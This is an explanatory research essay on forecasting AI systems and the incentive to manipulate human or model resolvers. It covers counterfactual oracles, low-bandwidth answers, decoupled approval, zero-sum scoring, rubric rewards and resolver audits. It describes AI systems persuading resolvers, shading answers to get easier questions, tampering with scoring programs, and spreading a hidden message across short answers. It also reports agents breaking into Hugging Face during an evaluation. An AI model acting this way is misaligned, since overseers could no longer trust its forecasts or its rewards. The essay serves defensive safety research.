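Armstrong and O'Rourke designed their counterfactual oracle for this situation. After the system answers a question, a random draw decides whether people will see the answer. Usually the system's episode ends there with no reward, and people then read the answer. With a small probability, the draw erases the answer before anyone can read it. An automatic program keeps a private copy, waits for the outcome, takes the result from a source fixed in advance, and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule.

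Let $I$ be 1 if the draw erases the answer and 0 if it does not. With the Brier loss, the reward is

$$-I\,(x-y)^2.$$

Only erased answers are scored, and an erased answer $x$ can't affect its label $y$, so the best answer is the probability of a yes label when nobody reads the forecast. For the resolver in the earlier example, that probability is 0.59, however strongly he would have leaned towards a forecast he had read. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents the design as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so the system gains no reward by influencing the first.

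Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If the prediction was erased before anyone saw it, a company earned a fixed amount. If people saw it, the company earned 70 per cent of that amount plus 60 per cent of the prediction. The network learned only from erased predictions, and its error on those fell to zero, but its published predictions stayed wrong. For a company that would have earned 6, it predicted 6, and the company then earned 7.8. A published prediction of 10.5 would have come true, but the training did not reward the network for finding it.

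Users have to understand that such a forecast describes what would happen without the forecast, which is what they want from a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks hopes that acting on the prediction will make it false. For example, an engineer who asks whether a dam will fail needs to know what will happen if nobody warns her.

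Training only on questions whose forecasts are erased leaves fewer labels. If a developer erases the forecasts for 1 per cent of 500 daily questions, 5 questions a day are available for training, and only about 3 of them will have a result on time if results go missing at FutureWorld's rate. The system would need 100 days to collect the labels that FutureWorld gets in one. Erasing 10 per cent shortens this to ten days but withholds 50 forecasts a day from the people who asked for them. A developer can train first on questions that have already resolved and use the erased ones only to keep the system up to date.

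The draw has to come after the system has answered. Paul Christiano, a researcher who took part in the 2019 oracle debate, makes this order central to a similar scheme in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict which questions will become training data, it can't answer those differently from the rest.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a version in which users get every answer, but the system plans with an internal model in which people always see a blank screen. The system therefore never observes anyone looking at a blank screen. It might learn from cases where people had received only an answer to some unrelated question, but then the protection depends on how accurately it models what people do without a forecast.

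### Which routes erasure closes

For questions that earn reward, erasing the answer prevents it from influencing the resolver, either directly or through a newspaper or website.

Even when the system's answer to one question is erased, its answers to related questions can influence the resolver. Suppose the draw erases the answer on one of the Strategy contracts, but the system's published answer on another contains an argument that a sale counts only once the company has disclosed it. A resolver who reads that argument may apply it to both. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, describe this as a general weakness, since answers to different questions can be logically connected. A developer can reduce it by erasing the answers to related questions as a group.

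Loose criteria remain a problem even when answers are hidden from resolvers. A resolver who doesn't see the system's answer can't take his definition of "suit" from it, but the system still scores best by forecasting how he will interpret the word. It therefore still answers 0.36 instead of 0.9, the chance that the outfit will be worn. It can also still answer "a significant new commitment on energy", which the scoring program may have to accept for almost any summit. And it can raise its score as much as before by exploiting a resolver's fixed habits, such as answering no whenever he can't access a database.

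Whether erasure stops a system from steering the choice of questions depends on what the system aims at. In the earlier conversation example, shading an answer cost 0.01 on the current question and could bring an easier next question, worth 0.2025. If 1 per cent of answers are erased, both the cost and the benefit count only one time in a hundred, so they shrink together. The only other change is that an erased answer can't affect what the user asks next. If $\Delta$ is the increase in the chance of the easier question, shading pays when

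$$0.99 \times 0.2025\,\Delta > 0.01.$$

Erasure raises the threshold for $\Delta$ only from 4.9 to 5.0 percentage points, so it makes almost no difference for a system that adds up its losses over many questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke instead assume a system that aims only at its score on the current question. The future term then disappears, and the system has no reason to shade.

### Objections to the counterfactual oracle

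Critics have questioned that assumption. In the comments on *Oracle paper*, the post that announced the design, a reader imagined an oracle that gives the same manipulative answer every time, knowing that somebody will eventually read it. Armstrong replied that such an oracle would gain nothing, because its reward covers a single episode, which ends before anyone reads the answer. The reader objected that this assumes the AI will behave well. Armstrong answered that the designers choose the reward, so in theory they can define it for one episode and train the AI accordingly.

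Choosing the reward doesn't determine what the trained system aims at. Rubi and Johannes stress that many different aims produce the same behaviour on the training data. One system might try to be accurate when it answers, while another tries to turn out accurate in hindsight. Both score equally well during training, but after deployment the second has a reason to influence the resolver after giving its answer. Rubi and Johannes think an aim limited to one question is a plausible default, but say that nobody can yet guarantee it or test for it.

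They also give a reason for optimism. A system trained with a proper scoring rule has to estimate probabilities anyway, and reporting them is simpler than calculating which report would score best. The two policies differ only when answers affect outcomes. Suppose a forecast of 80 per cent would make the probability 80 per cent, and a forecast of 30 per cent would make it 30 per cent. A system that maximises its expected score prefers 80, where its expected Brier loss is 0.16 instead of 0.21, while a system that only reports its estimates has no preference.

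How developers select systems also matters. A commenter on Wei Dai's post described a trainer that leaves a model unchanged when it succeeds and scrambles its parameters when it fails. The model that survives is one that keeps succeeding, including by making later episodes easier for itself, even though the trainer bases each decision on a single episode. Christiano replied that most commonly used algorithms are known to converge, at least roughly, on reward within each episode.

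Another objection is that users whose answer has been erased will want to ask again. If they do, the oracle is rewarded for the erased answer in a world where people read the second one, and the design fails. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating an erased question to another oracle. Rubi and Johannes expect operators to break this rule by rephrasing the question. A commenter on *Oracle paper* suggested telling the oracle to assume that all future answers will be erased as well. Armstrong replied that such a world is very unlikely. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, three erasures in a row happen once in a million attempts, and the people in that world would be frustrated and behave oddly. He would rather erase less often than allow repeats.

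Other companies' systems cause the same trouble even when nobody breaks a rule. Rubi and Johannes imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle answers as though nobody will read its own forecast, but people will read the other's, so each adjusts to the other until both reach a self-fulfilling forecast. Similarly, a resolver who can't see one company's forecast may read a competitor's that contains much the same argument. A commenter on Wei Dai's post traces the problem to separate random draws. If three companies each erase 1 per cent of their answers independently, all three answers to a question are erased one time in a million. A shared draw would erase all three 1 per cent of the time, but the competitors would have to agree to use one.

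The most basic objection is that somebody could tamper with the scoring program, since it runs on a physical machine. Wei Dai came to accept this during the discussion, having first thought that a stored answer, an independent label and a simple distance formula left nothing to attack. Training can't distinguish a model that tries to match the label from one that tries to obtain a low recorded loss, because they behave identically until tampering becomes possible. Even a model that tries to match the label might do so by changing the label. The reply is that tampering requires a break-in, which is much harder than writing a persuasive paragraph. But a break-in by present systems is a realistic possibility, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, during a security evaluation in July 2026. The scoring program and its stored labels therefore need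 ordinary computer security, on machines the system can't reach.

### A short list of permitted answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, lets people read every answer but makes the AI choose each one from a list written in advance, which can be as short as "yes" and "no". The design was originally meant to stop a very capable AI from persuading people to release it. If forecasts are limited in the same way, a resolver who reads one sees a number but no argument for it.

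Limiting the system to multiples of 0.1 from 0 to 1 loses little precision, since rounding adds at most $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ to the expected Brier loss. But a resolver can still lean towards a bare number, and in the earlier table a resolver who moved halfway towards the forecast made complete certainty the best answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge the equivalent problem for events. They consider a question safe if publishing the answer would not change which answer is best. They think the worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely just by naming it.

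Several short answers can also add up to a long one. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a developer who thinks that 5 bits, or 32 possible messages, is the safe limit but has a question with 1,024 possible answers, which requires 10 bits. Asking two oracles for 5 bits each is safe only if the developer can score the first before consulting the second. Otherwise each could supply half of a harmful message. A forecaster that answers 500 questions a day, choosing each answer from a list of eleven numbers, sends about 1,700 bits a day. That is enough for a couple of sentences, though somebody would have to decode them.

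One of their suggested uses would reintroduce the resolver's problem. To find the most promising research project, they would fund the oracle's choice and another picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice did. They allow this judgement to be "entirely subjective". An assessor who knows which project the oracle recommended may favour it, so the assessor has to be blind to the recommendation.

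### Scoring an answer that nobody published

Erasure wastes labels because a published answer is never rewarded. Another approach is to publish one answer and score a different one. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) developed it in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* for systems that learn from a person's approval of their actions. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, asks the person to judge the other, and trains only on that judgment. If the action it carries out tampers with the feedback, the benefit goes to the action being judged.

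They prove that decoupling removes the incentive to tamper if the tampering adds the same amount to every possible score. In their experiments in a simulated three-dimensional world, standard methods learned to tamper, while the decoupled versions avoided it and still did their tasks well. However, one of the two decoupled algorithms went back to tampering without a correction for how often the system asks about each action.

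A changed label does not add the same amount to every score. Turning a no into a yes reduces the loss of an answer of 0.9 from 0.81 to 0.01, but leaves the loss of an answer of 0.5 at 0.25. The proof therefore doesn't carry over to forecasting, although a weaker result does. Let $x$ be the published answer, $z$ the scored one, and $\bar r$ the average probability of a yes label over the answers the system might publish. Because the system draws $z$ separately, $z$ can't move the label, and its expected loss is

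$$(z-\bar r)^2+\bar r(1-\bar r).$$

The answer that scores best is $\bar r$. With the resolver who moves halfway from 0.59 towards the published forecast, a system that publishes 0.9 gets yes labels 74.5 per cent of the time, so training pulls its answers towards 0.745. When it publishes 0.745, the rate falls to about 67 per cent, and its answers keep falling down to 0.59. Ordinary scoring would have pushed the same system's answers to 1.

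Decoupling removes the reward for influence but doesn't undo existing influence. If the system habitually publishes an argument that raises the yes rate to 80 per cent, training moves its forecasts to 80 per cent and leaves the habit unchanged. The change takes little extra work for a developer who already uses GRPO, since with four answers to a question the trainer can publish one and learn from the other three.

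Later papers have returned to the idea but have not tested it on forecasts. *MONA* (2025) combines short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval to reduce cheating that takes several steps. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists decoupled feedback as one direction worth exploring to prevent systems from exploiting their rewards.

### Scoring systems against each other

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) studies forecasts that guide a decision. In one example, a hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70 per cent. For a certain type of patient, the true risk is 90 per cent without the care and 20 per cent with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70 per cent, the highest that doesn't trigger the care, because the patient will then probably die. Asking for two forecasts, one with the care and one without, doesn't solve the problem. The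 forecaster can falsely claim that the care would make things worse, and the hospital then withholds it and never finds out that the claim was wrong.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and rewarding each with its own score minus the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because doing so improves everyone's score equally. He proves that if the hospital also judges each treatment by its most favourable forecast, honest forecasting is an equilibrium and every equilibrium leads to the best treatment. No other symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, can achieve this. The proof assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities and that outcomes depend only on the treatment chosen.

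He also trained neural networks in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes. Without the remedy, the models became more accurate about the chosen action by influencing the choice, while their accuracy across all actions fell sharply. With the remedy, both kinds of accuracy rose. The remedy also removed manipulation that a model had already learned. A version that compared two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed it faster than training in an environment where manipulation was impossible.

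Hudson's method makes forecasts conditional on the decision they might influence. He doesn't discuss resolvers, and the method has no direct equivalent for them. If the decision is the resolver's ruling, the forecast becomes "if the resolver rules yes, the label will be yes", which is useless.

Zero-sum scoring alone still gives some protection. Suppose two systems both answer 0.59, and one of them changes its answer by $d$. If the resolver moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the new answer, the expected advantage over the rival is

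$$(\alpha d)^2-(d-\alpha d)^2=(2\alpha-1)d^2.$$

This is negative unless the resolver moves more than halfway. Competition is an improvement because a system scored alone gains a little from exaggerating even if the resolver leans only slightly.

It fails when one system has information about the resolver that its rival lacks. If the first system writes an argument that raises the yes rate to 80 per cent and answers 0.8, while the rival still answers 0.59, the first gains $0.21^2$, or about 0.044. This violates Hudson's assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities. Letting the rival read the argument before it answers would remove this advantage, but hiding the argument from the resolver is simpler.

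### Rewarding the reasoning instead of the outcome

A developer can also stop using labels as the training signal. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, reward a forecaster for how well it researches and reasons. They object to rewarding outcomes because questions can take weeks or months to resolve and luck strongly affects whether a forecast is right. Among 150 runs on 30 live Polymarket questions, runs with reasoning errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them.

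Their system works in segments, each covering one line of research. At the end of a segment, it writes a summary of its evidence and current probabilities, discards the raw search results and continues from the summary. A language model, GLM-5.2, then scores each segment without access to the outcome. The rubric has three criteria each for the searches, evidence, inferences, probabilities and summary, and each criterion is marked from 0 to 2. The reward is the average mark divided by the maximum of 2, but a fabricated fact or another serious violation sets it to −1.

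| Version of the 35-billion-parameter model | Brier loss, ForecastBench (229 questions) | Brier loss, Polymarket (126 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| Trained on example runs | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| Then rewarded by rubric, with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| Then rewarded by rubric, with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |

PPO is a related reinforcement learning method. The benchmarks' labels played no part in the reward, so the improvement can't come from learning to influence them. This suggests that the rubric measures something useful, though the gain from it varies a lot. On the Polymarket questions, which all came from a single week, most of the total improvement came before the rubric was introduced, and the GRPO version barely improved afterwards.

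This approach bases the reward on a judge's decisions instead of a resolver's. A resolver makes one decision per question and can often look up the answer. Chai and colleagues' judge makes fifteen decisions about every segment, so a forecast with four segments needs up to 60. Many are matters of opinion, such as whether a probability has "a defensible basis". The judge also has to read the system's account of its reasoning, so blinding is impossible. Mahmoud and colleagues showed with medical rubrics that a model can satisfy a list of criteria while its answers get worse.

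Outcomes are still a useful check here. If the rubric score keeps rising while the Brier loss on newly resolved questions doesn't fall, the system is probably learning to please the judge. Training gives the system no incentive to influence labels that never affect its reward.

### An audit of the resolver

A developer who has to let the resolver see answers, or who wants to know how much blinding matters, can run an experiment to measure how seeing the answer affects the label. Once the system's answer is final, a random draw decides whether the resolver sees it. The resolver follows the same procedure either way, and the developer compares the labels from the two groups. During the test, the developer should reward the system using only labels from the blind group, because using the others would reward persuasion.

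Comparing the overall share of yes labels can hide a strong effect. If the resolver leans towards the forecast, high forecasts lead to more yes labels and low forecasts to fewer, and the two changes may cancel out. The developer should therefore decide in advance to analyse forecasts above and below 50 per cent separately, or to count how often the label matches the side the forecast favoured.

The number of questions depends on the smallest effect worth finding. Let $p_1$ be the share of yes labels without the answer and $p_2$ the share with it. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 per cent significance test, each group needs about

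$$n=\frac{7.84\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

questions. The table starts from a share of 30 per cent. It uses the 13 minutes that careful manual resolution takes and the half a cent that UMA's automatic resolver costs per question.

| Share of yes labels when the resolver sees the answer | Questions per group | Work by hand, both groups | Cost with a model, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
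| 40% | 353 | 153 hours | 4 dollars |
| 35% | 1,372 | 595 hours | 14 dollars |
| 32% | 8,381 | 3,632 hours | 84 dollars |

Detecting a rise from 30 to 35 per cent is a sensible target, and at FutureWorld's rate of about 320 labels a day, collecting enough questions would take nine days. Each analysis requires that many questions, so a developer who tests high and low forecasts separately needs a full set of each.

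If the resolver is a model, the developer can do better by having it resolve every question twice in separate sessions, once with the answer and once without. Only the questions where the two labels differ are informative. If seeing the answer changes 7 per cent of labels from no to yes and 2 per cent from yes to no, about 280 questions are enough to detect the same five-point difference. People can then resolve the 25 or so questions with differing labels, which takes five to six hours.

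This manual check is necessary because seeing an answer can also improve the label, for example by pointing the resolver to an official document he had overlooked. If people who haven't seen the forecast usually agree with the blind label, the answers are misleading the resolver. If they usually agree with the label given with the answer visible, the resolver needs better search tools, which the developer can supply without showing him the answer.

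A result from testing a model is weak evidence about people. If people decide the real labels, the developer also needs to test people, perhaps on a few hundred questions, though a test that size can reveal only a large effect. Adding a group that sees the number without the argument would show which of the two matters, and whether a short list of permitted answers would be enough.

### Reading a null result

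Suppose the audit, with 1,372 questions per group, finds 30 per cent yes labels in both groups. The 95 per cent margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points, so the average effect of these answers on this resolver is probably smaller than that. This rules out persuasion strong enough to make a jump from 0.59 to 0.9 worthwhile, but the resolver could still lean enough towards the answers to make slight shading worthwhile.

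The audit would also miss the earlier case in which 2 per cent of resolvers were persuadable. If 30 per cent of labels were yes to begin with, those resolvers would raise the share by only 1.3 points, which would take nearly 20,000 questions per group to detect. Breaking the results down by resolver helps only if each resolver has resolved enough questions.

Training keeps changing the answers, so the developer has to repeat the audit for each new version. A harder test is to have another model write the most convincing case it can for the wrong label on questions whose outcome is already certain. If the resolver still labels those questions correctly, the null result is more reassuring.

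The comparison can't detect influence that reaches both groups. If a newspaper quotes the forecast and both groups read it, their labels shift together and the difference stays at zero. To detect this, the developer has to withhold some forecasts from everyone, as the counterfactual oracle does. Its erased questions can serve as the comparison group, but with five erased questions a day, it would take about four and a half months to detect a rise from 30 to 35 per cent. Even then, a difference could mean that the published forecasts had changed the events themselves, so someone would still have to check a sample of the labels against what happened.
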